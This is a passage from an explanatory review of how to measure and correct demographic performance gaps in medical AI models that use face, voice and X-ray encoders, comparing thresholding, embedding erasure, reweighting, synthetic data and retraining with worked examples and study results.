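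These calculations treat each model as fixed, but retraining a model can change its results. Zhou repeated the retinal experiments with five random seeds. Nature Portfolio's *Reporting Summary* for that study states that the researchers did no formal sample size calculation because there were no established methods for machine-learning classification. But comparing the sensitivities of two finished models is a standard statistical problem.

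### From X-rays to faces and voices

The study designs and sample size calculations work equally well for faces and voices. The X-ray studies also give good reason to check the labels and to adapt every encoder the same way. But the size of a gap on X-rays, or which group does worse, is weak evidence about a gap in diagnosing syndromes or dementia.

Khan and colleagues found the smallest gaps in encoders pretrained on everyday photographs, but this finding is especially unlikely to carry over to face models. Everyday photographs don't show lungs, so their racial mix has no obvious way to favour one group's X-rays. A face encoder pretrained on photographs of celebrities, however, learns about the same features it will later have to interpret in patients, and many of these features vary with ancestry.

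Balancing patients may also have a different effect on face encoders. Alloula and colleagues found that radiology encoders separated images more by procedure type or viewing angle than by race or sex, but a face encoder may separate patients strongly by ancestry. A genetics team could measure that separation among patients with the same syndrome before deciding whom to recruit.

For genetic syndromes, combining the experiments on five face collections and two mixes of patient ancestry would require training ten models, which is feasible. Finding enough test patients of each ancestry would be harder.

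For voices, *SpeechDx* compared 12 frozen encoders on the same patients. The same recordings could be used to add a model based on conventional acoustic features and to report every result by age and sex. However, the dementia test set is so small that only a very large gap could be distinguished from chance.

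## Corrections that leave the encoder unchanged

A team that finds a gap may be unable to retrain the encoder because it has too few patients or because, like outside users of Google's X-ray encoder, it receives only embeddings, not the weights. It can still move the threshold at which the test flags a patient, edit the embeddings, or retrain the small clinical model that uses them. These corrections take little compute, but they can't add information that the encoder did not capture.

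### A lower threshold for one group

The simplest correction gives each group its own threshold. Suppose healthy people's scores centre on 0 in both groups, while sick people's scores centre on 1.5 in group A and 1.0 in group B. All the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, then

sensitivity = Φ(average score of sick people − threshold)

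specificity = Φ(threshold)

| | Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.75 | 77% | 77% |
| Group B, same threshold | 0.75 | 60% | 77% |
| Group B, lower threshold | 0.25 | 77% | 60% |

Lowering group B's threshold to 0.25 equalizes sensitivity but cuts the group's specificity from 77% to 60%. If 1,000 people from group B take the test and 100 of them are ill, the lower threshold finds about 17 more sick people and causes about 157 more false alarms. Whether that is worth it depends on what happens after a false alarm.

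The underlying problem is that the scores of sick and healthy people overlap more in group B. For these curves, the AUC is Φ(difference between the averages / √2), or 0.86 for group A and 0.76 for group B. Changing the threshold can reduce errors among sick people only by increasing them among healthy people, or the reverse, and it leaves both AUCs unchanged.

Separate thresholds for each group work much better when one group's scores are shifted by a constant amount. If everyone in group B, sick or healthy, scored 0.5 lower than their counterparts in group A, the AUCs would be equal, and lowering B's threshold by 0.5 would close the gap completely. Some speech systems seem to be closer to this case. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes a speaker verification study in which Jain and Wang set separate thresholds for women, men and children of different ages. At the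 same target rate of false acceptances, the system wrongly rejected fewer people from the groups that a shared threshold had penalised.

A tool that ranks syndromes has no such threshold to move, although developers can add patients to its gallery, as they did with GestaltMatcher.

### Equalized odds by coin toss

Equalized odds requires both sensitivity and specificity to match across groups. A ROC curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every threshold. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) explains that thresholds can satisfy equalized odds where the groups' curves intersect. In the example, the curves meet only at the ends, where the test flags nobody or everybody.

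Hardt and colleagues get around this with randomness. Suppose the team sets group B's threshold at 0.5, which gives a sensitivity and specificity of 69%. It keeps group A's threshold at 0.75 but ignores the result for a random 30% of group A's patients and tosses a coin instead. Group A's sensitivity is then

0.7 × 77% + 0.3 × 50% = 69%

and its specificity falls to 69% in the same way. The groups are now equal, but only because the test has become worse for group A.

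*Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) objects that such rules can treat similar people differently. Hardt and colleagues' method for scores sets two thresholds per group and decides at random for scores between them. In that range, the score doesn't affect the decision even if it is accurate, and people in one group may be unable to get the odds offered to people in the other.

Calibrated equalized odds, which Pleiss and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires the scores to be calibrated within each group. A score is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients who get a score of 30% are ill. Hardt and colleagues cite a proof that scores calibrated within each group don't generally satisfy equalized odds, so the method equalizes only one of the two types of error, or a weighted sum of both.

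They do this by withholding information from the better-served group. Suppose 30% of the people tested in each group are ill, and that the average score of sick people is 60% in group A and 50% in group B. The method gives a random third of group A a score of 30%, whatever their recordings sound like. Sick people in group A then average

2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 30% = 50%

The scores remain calibrated because 30% of the people who received the uninformative score are ill. But a third of group A's patients have in effect not taken the test.

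Calibrating a score within each group doesn't by itself make decisions equal. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) proves that applying a single threshold to such a score can leave flagged people in one group more likely to be ill than those flagged in the other.

### Calibrating a voice disorder detector

A more useful form of calibration corrects each group's probabilities without discarding anyone's result. Estevez, Bonomi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Global Metrics*, tried this with a detector of voice disorders built on HuBERT. They tested it on 1,974 German speakers, grouped by sex and three age ranges. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 82% overall, but 58% for people over 55 of either sex. The detector tended to classify healthy older people as disordered and disordered people aged 14 to 30 as healthy.

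The researchers left the finished detector alone and adjusted its output separately for each of the six groups:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a disorder to the probability of no disorder. A value of *a* below 1 makes the detector less confident, and *b* shifts all of a group's scores up or down. The adjustment improved the probabilities and reduced overconfidence, but it didn't help the detector tell sick and healthy people apart, because it keeps a group's scores in the same order.

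If a model's probabilities are accurate, a clinic can choose a threshold by weighing the harm of a missed disorder against that of a false alarm. Estevez and colleagues treat a missed disorder as three times as harmful as a false alarm, so the best rule is to flag anyone whose probability of having the disorder exceeds 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

However, the correction relies on data from very few healthy older people, 19 women and 16 men. It also assumes the dataset's disease rates. Of the 361 older men, 345 had a disorder, so an older man whose voice gives no evidence either way would get a probability of about 96%. At a clinic where 30% of older men have a disorder, his probability should be 30%. A clinic that knows its own rates can adjust for the difference.

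Estevez and colleagues think HuBERT's limitations may partly explain the poor results for older people. The clinical data could also explain them, because a detector trained on so few healthy older voices could easily learn to treat old age as a sign of disorder.

### Removing a group from the embeddings

If a clinical model misuses information about age or sex, a team can try to delete that information from the embeddings before the model sees them. An early method is iterative null-space projection, which Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, describe briefly. The team trains a linear classifier to predict the group. The classifier's weights w define a direction in the embedding space, and the team removes each embedding x's component along it:

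new x = x − (w·x / w·w) w

It then trains another classifier on what remains and repeats the process until no linear classifier can predict the group. Each round deletes another direction, along with any other information the encoder stored there.

LEACE does the job in one step. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, prove that linear models can learn nothing about a group from embeddings exactly when every group has the same average embedding. One half of the proof is short. A linear score is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, so its average for a group depends only on that group's average embedding. If the averages match, no linear model can achieve a lower average loss than one that gives everybody the same prediction. The formula is

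new x = x − W⁺PW(x − average embedding)

W rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that differs on average between groups, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two groups, LEACE removes a single direction. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear edit achieves the same result with a smaller average squared change to the embeddings.

The guarantee covers only averages. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, each averaging 0 for both women and men. If the second number is always −2 or 2 for women and 0 for men, every linear score has the same average for both sexes, but squaring the second number identifies the sex every time. A clinical model with a hidden layer could learn to distinguish the sexes this way.

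### What erasure leaves behind

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a non-linear model can recover after LEACE. The study used LEACE to remove visible attributes, such as high cheekbones, from four general-purpose image encoders' representations of CelebA photographs. On the data used to fit LEACE, linear classifiers had an AUC of exactly 0.5, as the proof requires. On new people, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks scored 0.86 to 0.90. A team that tested only linear classifiers on the fitting data would wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

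The guarantee can fail badly for linear models too when LEACE is applied to people it was not fitted on. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, fitted LEACE on 40 speakers to remove speaker identity from HuBERT embeddings. A linear classifier trained to recognise 40 other speakers was right 80% of the time before removal and 54% afterwards, against about 3% for guessing. Fitting LEACE on the same speakers used for testing did reduce accuracy to 3%.

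Fitting on 1,172 speakers helped, but getting speaker-identification accuracy below 7% required deleting 500 of the 768 dimensions, which raised the phoneme recognition error rate from 12% to 17%. Sex should be easier to remove than identity, because new speakers don't bring new categories. But after an attempt to remove binary gender from a fine-tuned text encoder, a classifier could still predict it with 68% accuracy on new data, compared with 54% for always guessing the more common gender.

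For speech, the result also depends on the layer. Krishnan and colleagues removed gender information from each layer of two speech recognition models, one layer at a time. In the early layers, a non-linear classifier could still detect it, and a linear classifier could often detect it again in the next layer. Gender information did not return in the last two layers, probably because fine-tuning for transcription had already confined it to the first and last moments of each recording.

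Removal barely affected transcription by wav2vec 2.0, whose word error rate on audiobooks went from 2.76% to 2.77%. HuBERT's rose from 2.07% to 2.90%, which is 40% more errors. The paper's conclusion that removal has little effect on transcription is therefore true of wav2vec 2.0 but not of HuBERT.

Linear corrections may work poorly on age, the trait that most often confounds dementia models. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* found that its speaker embeddings encoded gender strongly and linearly, but age and accent more weakly and mainly in non-linear form. A linear method would leave much of the information about age and accent in place.

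Few of these experiments tested whether removal makes a model fairer. *ACES* (Parekh, 2026) tested this for transcription, using 700 recordings in seven English accents. Halving the accent component in one layer of wav2vec 2.0 raised the average word error rate from 32.7% to 33.0% and widened the gap between the best and worst accents from 21.3 to 21.7 points. Parekh argues that the encoder uses the same directions for accents and for speech sounds. The changes are too small to show that removal does harm, but neither measure improved.

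A team can also alter the recording instead of the embedding. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* describes work by Prananta and colleagues, who changed the tempo of dysarthric speech to match that of healthy speakers, which narrowed the gap in phoneme errors. This could improve a transcript, but in a test for Parkinson's disease it could remove one of the symptoms.

### When age or sex is medically informative

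Removing group information is most costly when the disease is more common in one group. Suppose 60% of the older people and 20% of the younger people in a memory clinic have dementia, and that a linear model's scores average 1 for patients and 0 for healthy people at any age. The average score is then 0.6 for older people and 0.2 for younger ones. That difference is legitimate, because more of the older people are ill, but LEACE forces the two averages to be equal. He and colleagues show that, if the distance d between sick and healthy scores stays the same in both groups, people with the same diagnosis must end up with different scores:

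older person's score − younger person's score = −(60% − 20%) × d

With d = 1, erasure makes an older patient score 0.4 lower than an equally ill younger patient. This bias will cause the test to miss more patients in the older group, which has more disease.

He and colleagues found this effect in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. They removed information about chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. The lung had collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. The table gives the AUC for detecting a collapsed lung.

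| Clinical model | No removal | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Some loss might be welcome, since a model that merely detects tubes can't find untreated patients. But the linear model also got worse at finding collapsed lungs in patients without tubes, dropping from 0.886 to 0.808. The neural network lost little because it could still use non-linear information, including information about the tube.

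The last column shows a variant that He and colleagues designed. It equalizes the average embeddings separately among sick and healthy people, so it doesn't penalize a group for having more disease. It recovered about three quarters of the linear model's loss and hid the tube about as well from people who already knew the diagnosis. But it needs enough patients in every combination of group and diagnosis, and only about 100 of the images used to fit it showed a tube without a collapsed lung.

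A lower AUC after removal may mean only that the model has lost a shortcut, as in most of Sharma's tests.

### Retraining the last layer

With a frozen encoder, the clinical model is often a single linear layer, which a team can retrain in seconds. The team selects equal numbers of sick and healthy people from each group and trains a new layer on their embeddings. Group membership no longer predicts illness in these data, so treating it as a sign of illness would not make the new layer more accurate. Unlike erasure, this method leaves information about group membership in the embedding, so the model can still use it to interpret other features, such as pitch.

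The smallest combination of group and diagnosis limits the size of a balanced dataset. In the dementia study by Gulzar and colleagues, the smallest combination was healthy men, who made up only 39 of the 229 people, so the balanced set had 4 × 39 = 156 people. Training on it closed the sensitivity gap between women and men but left most of the specificity gap. The test groups were too small to show whether the remaining gap was real.

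Kirichenko and colleagues showed that, with enough data, retraining the last layer can remove a spurious correlation. Retraining can't add features that the encoder lacks, however, and it left some of the bias that Salman and colleagues had deliberately introduced.

A team can also take its embeddings from another layer, and the best layer depends on the condition. Gulzar and colleagues detected dementia best with layers 9 and 10 of wav2vec 2.0. On balanced data, layer 2 was best for detecting depression among people with dementia, but the average of its sensitivity and specificity was only 57% to 61%.

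Choosing the layer with the smallest measured gap is risky, because that gap may be small only by chance. Suppose all 12 layers have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and each measurement has an independent standard error of 9 points, which is realistic for a study of this size. The chance that at least one layer will show a gap of less than 3 points in either direction is then about 85%. In practice the chance is lower, because the layers are measured on the same patients and their errors are correlated, but some risk remains. The team should choose the layer on one set of patients and measure the gap on another.

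### Making some patients worse off

Philosophers call it levelling down when a policy achieves equality by harming the better-off without helping anyone else. The coin toss does this, because it makes the test miss eight more of every 100 sick people in group A and wrongly flag eight more of every 100 healthy ones, without helping anyone in group B. Calibrated equalized odds has the same flaw. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* similarly notes that a narrow measured gap doesn't imply fairness if a system works poorly for everyone.

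Hardt and colleagues argue that their standard shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. This is persuasive for loans, since a lender loses money when its predictions get worse. In medicine, a missed diagnosis mostly harms the patient, so the argument holds only if a regulator or a buyer makes the developer pay for such errors. Hardt and colleagues also offer the milder standard of equal sensitivity, which needs no coin tosses. A team can meet it by changing only group B's threshold, but the model then wrongly flags more healthy people in that group.

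Lowering one group's sensitivity can also be fair if follow-up appointments are limited. In the first example, the groups are of equal size and 20% of each group is ill. If the clinic raises group A's threshold to 1.02 and lowers group B's to 0.52, it flags about as many people as before, and sensitivity becomes 68% in both groups. It finds nine fewer of every 100 sick people in group A and eight or nine more in group B. This is redistribution rather than levelling down, because group A's loss makes group B's gain possible.

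Some corrections reduce errors for one group without increasing them for another. Voice models for Parkinson's disease tend to be less accurate for people aged 55 or under. In *Beyond Fairness*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2023) masked the parts of the input most closely related to age and combined several models, which improved detection for younger patients without worsening it for older ones. This required new training, whereas changing the threshold of a finished model can only redistribute its errors. A hospital can tell whether a correction harmed either group only if the developer reports sensitivity and specificity for each group before and after it, because the gap between groups can shrink even when results get worse for one of them.

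### Missing group labels

Most of these corrections require group labels. Separate thresholds and calibration require a label for every new patient. LEACE requires labels only while the team fits it, and last-layer retraining only while the team balances the data. Choosing a layer for its small gap between groups requires labels for testing.

Clinical datasets often lack the demographic labels needed for correction. Of the 16 largest medical image collections listed in *Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Queiroz, Carlos and colleagues, 2026), eight have no age, sex or race labels, and only three include race. A team could estimate the missing labels from faces or voices, but the estimates may be least accurate for the groups that the correction is meant to help.

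*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) points out that the standard method assumes correct group labels. In the first example, suppose the records wrongly place one in five of group B's patients in group A, regardless of their scores. Those patients keep the threshold of 0.75, so group B's sensitivity rises to 74% instead of 77%. Any group A patients recorded as group B get the lower threshold, which raises their false-positive rate from 23% to 40%.

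## Corrections that retrain the model

Retraining can sometimes teach a model something new about the patients it handles badly, which moving a threshold or editing an embedding can't do. A team can give some patients more weight, add altered or artificial examples, or penalise the model when its embeddings reveal a patient's group. The more expensive options are replacing the encoder, pretraining a new one or recruiting more patients.

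### Making some patients count more

Reweighting changes how much each patient contributes to the training loss. In frequency reweighting, the weight depends on the patient's group and diagnosis:

weight = (people in the group × people with the diagnosis) / (all people × people in the group with the diagnosis)

One correction compares the number of people who would have each combination of group and diagnosis if the two were unrelated with the number who actually have it. For example, a memory clinic might have recordings of 200 people, half of them older, with dementia much more common in the older half.

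| | People | Expected if age and dementia were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, dementia | 80 | 55 | 0.69 |
| Older, healthy | 20 | 45 | 2.25 |
| Younger, dementia | 30 | 55 | 1.83 |
| Younger, healthy | 70 | 45 | 0.64 |

After weighting, each age group counts as 55 people with dementia and 45 healthy people, so the model gains nothing by treating an old voice as a sign of dementia. Reweighting also keeps every participant, whereas Gulzar and colleagues dropped 73 of their 229 participants to balance their dementia data.

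Frequency reweighting corrects a spurious correlation, but it does nothing for a group that is merely scarce. If a group makes up 5% of the patients and has the usual mix of diagnoses, all its weights are 1. To make a scarce group count more, a team can use

weight = all people / (number of groups × people in the patient's group)

If training gave equal total weight to a group of ten people and a group of 190, each person in the smaller group would count 19 times as much as each person in the larger one. A wrong diagnosis in the smaller group would also count 19 times as much, and Ng and colleagues point out that diagnoses of mild cognitive impairment vary considerably.

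### Altered recordings and artificial patients

Oversampling adds extra recordings from a group to the training data. Exact copies have almost the same effect as weighting the originals more heavily, so teams usually alter the copies. *The Voice of Equity*, the multilingual dementia study by Haghbin and colleagues, tried three simple alterations: moving part of a recording from one end to the other, blanking out a band of frequencies, and blanking out a short stretch of time.

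The researchers also created artificial recordings by voice conversion, which keeps a speaker's words but changes the voice to someone else's. They described each speaker by three acoustic features and paired speakers to maximize the total difference within pairs. Software then converted each recording into the voice of the other speaker in the pair.

This pairing may have removed signs of illness. In earlier work, the researchers had found that these three features were the most strongly linked to cognitive test scores, so pairing opposites could put a patient's words into a healthier-sounding voice. The conversion software also uses WavLM to capture the words, so it may work less well for voices that WavLM captures badly.

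The text-to-speech method generates the words as well as the voice. A language model fine-tuned on the study's transcripts generated new transcripts for a given diagnosis, age, sex, education and language. A speech generator then converted them to speech in the voice of a real participant, copied from a ten-second sample. The researchers describe matching voices by diagnosis but don't mention matching by age, so a transcript written for an 85-year-old could be spoken in a 65-year-old's voice.

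### Penalising the model for revealing a group

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which tries to predict a patient's group from the embedding. The encoder learns to support the diagnosis while making the adversary fail:

encoder's loss = diagnosis loss − λ × adversary's loss

The adversary learns to recognise a person's group from the encoder's output. Gradient reversal flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the same error trains the encoder to make the group harder to recognise.

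The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the adversary's loss is 0.10 when it classifies sex accurately and 0.69 when it does no better than chance. With λ at 0.05, the value that worked best for Haghbin and colleagues, hiding sex lowers the penalty term in the encoder's loss by 0.05 × (0.69 − 0.10), or about 0.03. The encoder's total loss therefore falls only if hiding sex raises the diagnosis loss by less than 0.03.

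Like erasure, adversarial training has a problem when a disease is more common in one group. In the earlier example, 60% of the older people and 20% of the younger people at a clinic have dementia, with equal numbers in each age group. An adversary given only the correct diagnosis could predict "older" for everyone with dementia and "younger" for everyone else, and be right 70% of the time. The penalty would therefore discourage correct diagnoses. Giving the adversary the diagnosis as well as the embedding would avoid this, because the encoder would have to hide only the information about age that the diagnosis doesn't already provide.

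### Two dementia models and 2,058 speakers

Haghbin and colleagues compared these methods on recordings of up to 30 seconds from 2,058 people, of whom 1,140 were cognitively healthy, 268 had mild cognitive impairment and 650 had Alzheimer's disease. Most spoke English, and the rest spoke Spanish or Mandarin. The test set had 412 people.

One model, called the combined model here, joins a multilingual version of HuBERT to a text encoder, and the researchers fine-tuned both parts. For the other, the Whisper model, they trained only small adapters in the top layers of Whisper's encoder and decoder.

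For each group, the study's main measure averages the shares of healthy people, people with mild impairment and people with Alzheimer's whom the model labels correctly, so it differs from ordinary sensitivity. Guessing would score about 33%. Before any correction, both models scored about 46% for people over 80, compared with 77% to 83% for younger groups.

| Correction | Combined model, people over 80 | Whisper model, people over 80 |
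|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 46.5% |
| Best oversampling method | 50.0% (voice conversion) | 50.4% (time shifting) |
| Frequency reweighting | 59.4% | 55.1% |
| Calibration and thresholds for each group | no figure given | 59.3% |
| Best overall configuration | 61.4% (voice conversion and reweighting by age) | 57.8% (reweighting by language) |

Reweighting helped the oldest people much more than oversampling did in both models. Oversampling's best gain was about four percentage points in both the Whisper model and the combined model, although the abstract describes its gains for the Whisper model as minimal.

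The researchers report that adversarial training left the major gaps nearly unchanged, though they give no numbers. This agrees with Herron and colleagues' finding that fairness fine-tuning, which included an adversary, barely changed the gaps in speech encoders.

The oldest people made up 35% of the participants, while the youngest group, aged 46 to 65, made up 12% and got the best results. Giving more weight to smaller age groups would therefore have favored the youngest most. A link between age and diagnosis in the training data is a more likely target for the correction than a shortage of older people, although the disease may also be harder to hear in very old voices.

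The poor performance for people over 80 doesn't seem to be caused by one encoder. The Whisper model, whose encoder learned from transcribed speech, did as badly for this group as the combined model, though Haghbin and colleagues suggest that HuBERT's self-supervised training made the combined model sensitive to irregularities in older voices.

### Gains for some, losses for others

Oversampling raised the detection of mild impairment in people over 80 from 12% to 32% in the combined model and from 14% to 29% in the Whisper model. These figures are consistent with a test set containing only 18 such people, so the larger improvement amounts to about four people. In the combined model, the average rate of correct labels across healthy people, people with mild impairment and people with Alzheimer's rose by less than four points in this age group. The rates for healthy people and people with Alzheimer's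 must therefore have fallen by a total of about nine points, which means the model mislabelled more people in one or both of those groups.

In the Whisper model, group thresholds helped people over 80 more than reweighting did, but the score for the youngest group was only 68%, compared with 79% under reweighting by language. Haghbin and colleagues report that some of the other methods also helped the oldest people at the expense of younger ones. They say results for people aged 66 to 80 held up under the best configurations, at 68% to 69%. But if the initial range of 77% to 83% included this age group, its score fell by at least eight points.

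The next table shows what the best configuration of each model did for other groups.

| Group | Combined model, before | After | Whisper model, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 57.7% | 69.9% | 60.2% | 68.1% |
| Men | 57.2% | 62.3% | 60.4% | 62.5% |
| English speakers | 57.0% | 66.0% | 62.3% | 67.5% |
| Spanish speakers | 44.5% | 43.2% | 47.9% | 53.6% |
| People with graduate degrees | 45.8% | 62.4% | 43.8% | 50.9% |

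Women and men had almost equal scores before retraining. Afterwards, both scored higher, but women were ahead by about eight points in one model and six in the other. A team that checked only the gap between age groups would have missed this new gap between the sexes.

Frequency reweighting alone raised the combined model's score for women from 58% to 72%. This is hard to explain, because the method leaves the total weight of each diagnosis unchanged. Unless sex and diagnosis were closely linked in the data, weights based on sex would have been close to 1, and training would hardly have changed. The study's error bars show only how much results varied across five training runs, not how much they would vary with different patients. The researchers also report mainly the best method of each type, which tends to exaggerate how well the methods work.

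Gaps in the records limit comparisons by race and education. Race was available for only about 8% of participants (roughly 165 people), so the study can't show whether any correction helped or harmed a racial group. Education was missing for 35%, and the researchers estimated it from age, sex and language, so some people counted as having a graduate degree may not have one.

### Spanish and Mandarin speakers

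The configuration of the combined model that worked best for older people slightly worsened results for Spanish speakers and widened their gap with English speakers from 12 points to 23. In the Whisper model, reweighting by language raised the score for Spanish speakers by about six points, but English speakers gained almost as much, so the gap stayed at about 14 points. Oversampling did not help Spanish speakers in either model, and group thresholds made no measurable difference for them.

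The recordings may explain why. Over 90% of the Spanish speakers read sentences aloud, while many English speakers did tasks such as describing a picture, in which they had to find their own words. Reading aloud gives a model little evidence of word-finding problems, and weighting the recordings differently cannot add that evidence. Collecting picture descriptions in Spanish would address the problem more directly.

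When the researchers replaced the combined model's multilingual text encoder with one pretrained only on Spanish, the score for Spanish speakers rose from 44.5% to 53.3%. This suggests that a more suitable encoder can reduce a gap, although the new encoder was also fine-tuned separately on the 225 Spanish speakers in the training data. The test set included only 79 Spanish speakers.

All the Mandarin speakers in the dataset had mild impairment, and both models gave every Mandarin speaker that diagnosis. Frequency reweighting can't break this link because the dataset has no healthy Mandarin speakers to give more weight to. The researchers therefore trained both models further on 51 people from a separate collection of 87 Mandarin speakers, 47 with mild impairment and 40 healthy. Both models then had an F1 score of about 83 on 19 others from that collection.

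That is encouraging for such a small number of new patients, but the margin of error was 10 to 11 points, and that excludes the uncertainty from having only 19 people. If the score is for detecting impairment, a model that labelled everyone as impaired would score about 70.

### Synthetic faces for rare disorders

Generated photographs of patients are most attractive for genetic disorders with only a few dozen known real ones. In *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 1,289 real photographs and up to 1,727 generated ones to tell ten disorders apart. They tested the models on 558 real photographs of other patients.

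One model was a version of GestaltMatcher-Arc with a frozen face encoder and a trainable layer above it. The researchers also gave rarer disorders more weight:

weight = 0.5 + 0.5 × (photographs of the rarest disorder / photographs of this disorder)

Rarer classes got larger weights. The rarest class, with 41 training photographs, had a weight of 1, and the most common, with 312, had a weight of 0.57. Adding synthetic faces raised top-1 accuracy from 89.2% to at most 90.2%, which is about six more photographs classified correctly. The average gain was the same with and without the weights.

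The benefit varied by disorder. For 22q11.2 deletion syndrome, the rarest of the ten, accuracy rose by up to 17.5 points, but that is only about three of 19 test photographs. For Rubinstein-Taybi syndrome, accuracy fell by up to six points, or two of 35 photographs. The other model, GestaltMML, which also uses clinical text, improved from 68.8% to 74.3% overall but got worse at three disorders.

Liao and colleagues used the same 558 photographs to choose the best stage of training and to report accuracy, so the figures are probably too high. The larger training sets also meant more training steps, which may account for some of the gain. The study does not break down its results by ancestry, sex or age, although GestaltMML received these details where they were known.

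In *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?*, Feng, Long and colleagues (2026) trained models to recognize 103 childhood disorders using only generated faces. The best model had a top-1 accuracy of 13.3%, compared with 15.9% for the best model trained on real photographs. All six network designs did worse with 10,000 synthetic faces than with 8,000, perhaps because the researchers added the most realistic faces first. They don't report results by group either. Chen and colleagues, who developed FaceKit, note that the collection behind these faces has no demographic information for individual photographs.

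Missing records are a common obstacle. *Approximating facial expression effects on diagnostic accuracy via generative AI* (2024) looked for photographs of patients with diverse ancestry, but often couldn't determine a patient's ancestry.

### Generators can repeat the shortage

A generator trained on patients tends to reproduce their mix of ancestries. Suppose a disorder has photographs of 38 European and two African patients. If 160 generated faces follow the same proportions, eight (still 5%) will look African, and all eight will be variations on two people.

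All the patients in *Generative adversarial networks for anonymous acneic face dataset generation* (2024) were of one ethnicity, so the generated faces were too. Starting from a general collection of faces doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Israeli Face Database (IFD)* (2025) explains that realistic faces of a particular ethnicity are hard to generate because the largest image collections are heavily skewed towards US content.

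Kirchhoff, Hustinx and colleagues (2025), in *GestaltGAN*, trained a generator on 3,209 photographs of patients with 20 disorders and about 31,000 photographs of unaffected people. It produced convincing faces: experts choosing from four disorders were right for 48.5% of the synthetic portraits and 48% of the real ones. To strengthen the features of each disorder, the researchers added a penalty to the training:

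total loss = realism loss + α × GestaltMatcher's rank for the intended disorder

If GestaltMatcher recognises a disorder better in European faces, this penalty will push the generator towards the disorder as it appears in those faces. The generator could then pass GestaltMatcher's weakness on to the next model. The portraits' main results aren't broken down by ancestry, so they don't show whether this happens.

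FaceKit's generator takes only the name of the disorder as input, so users can't request a particular ancestry. Its faces are slightly too uniform, with about 6% less variance than real patients on a typical measurement. They reproduce the differences between disorders more accurately for disorders with more training patients. The correlation with the real differences was 0.95 for disorders with 60 to 99 training patients and 0.60 for those with fewer than 20.

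Chen and colleagues also compared photographs of 434 people who had 22q11.2 deletion syndrome with photographs of healthy people of European, African and Asian ancestry. The syndrome changed nearly all the facial measurements by about the same proportion in each group, although the groups' healthy averages differed. Developers might therefore be able to create images of patients from missing groups, for example by having a generator apply changes learned from European patients to healthy African faces. The study covered only one syndrome and included only 51 African and 31 Asian patients, so the result may not hold for other syndromes.

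The pain study *SynPain* comes closer to testing by demographic group, because its age-matched synthetic faces improved a detector's performance on real clinical data.

### Replacing or pretraining the encoder

Switching to a better-documented encoder takes little more work than retraining the clinical model. With the documentation, a team can rule out an encoder whose training data included no children, or find out whether a test photograph was in the pretraining data. A better-documented encoder isn't necessarily fairer, so the team still has to compare encoders on its own patients. Replacing the text encoder helped Spanish speakers in the dementia study, but the choice between the two models' speech encoders made no difference for people over 80.

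Pretraining a new encoder gives a team the most control but costs the most. Queiroz and colleagues warn that the cost of data, staff and computing limits this work to a few countries, institutions and companies, and that people in regions such as Africa have said they can't build these models. The populations left out of internet collections are therefore often the least able to pretrain a replacement.

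There is good reason to expect that adding underrepresented groups to pretraining data would help face models, since leaving a racial group out clearly reduced accuracy for that group. The case is weaker for voice models, because Herron and colleagues found broadly the same gaps whether an encoder had learned from 960 hours of English or 436,000 hours in 53 languages. However, they did not test an encoder whose pretraining data deliberately included many children or very old people, and they still recommend research on fairer pretraining.

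Self-supervised pretraining has a practical advantage here because it needs no diagnoses. A team could record hundreds of healthy 85-year-olds far more easily than it could find hundreds with confirmed early dementia. Those recordings might help the encoder represent old voices better, but the team would still need recordings of patients to train the clinical model to recognize dementia.

### Weighing the options

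Recruiting patients from groups missing from the training data is the correction with the best evidence for face models. When Lesmann and colleagues replaced some of the European patients in the training data with non-European patients, diagnosis improved greatly for most of the non-European groups they studied. Recruitment is slow, however, and for the rarest disorders there may be nobody to recruit.

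| Option | Data needed | Access to the encoder | Evidence in patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Group labels for the training patients | Not essential | 9 to 13 points better for people over 80 with dementia models; gap between women and men widened |
| Altered copies of recordings | Group labels for the training patients | Not essential | About 4 points better for people over 80 in one model |
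| Synthetic patients | Enough real patients to train or guide a generator | Not essential | About 4 points better for people over 80 in one model; no results by ancestry for syndromes |
| Adversarial training | Group labels for the training patients | Weights, to retrain them | Little change in dementia models |
| Another encoder | Patients from each group for testing | Permission to use the new one | Better for Spanish speakers with a Spanish text encoder |
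| New pretraining | A very large collection of faces or voices | Full control | Larger face collections improved syndrome diagnosis; effect by ancestry unknown |
| More patients | New patients with reliable diagnoses | Not essential | Large gains by ancestry for syndromes; a small, promising test in Mandarin |

A team that receives only embeddings can reweight its patients or recruit more, but it can retrain only the clinical model. The gains from reweighting in the dementia study came from models whose encoders were at least partly trainable, so they may be smaller with a frozen encoder. Reweighting is still sensible to try first, because it needs no new recordings and only one more training run. If a group's results barely change, the team should check what those patients were asked to do and how doctors diagnosed them before it pays for a new encoder.
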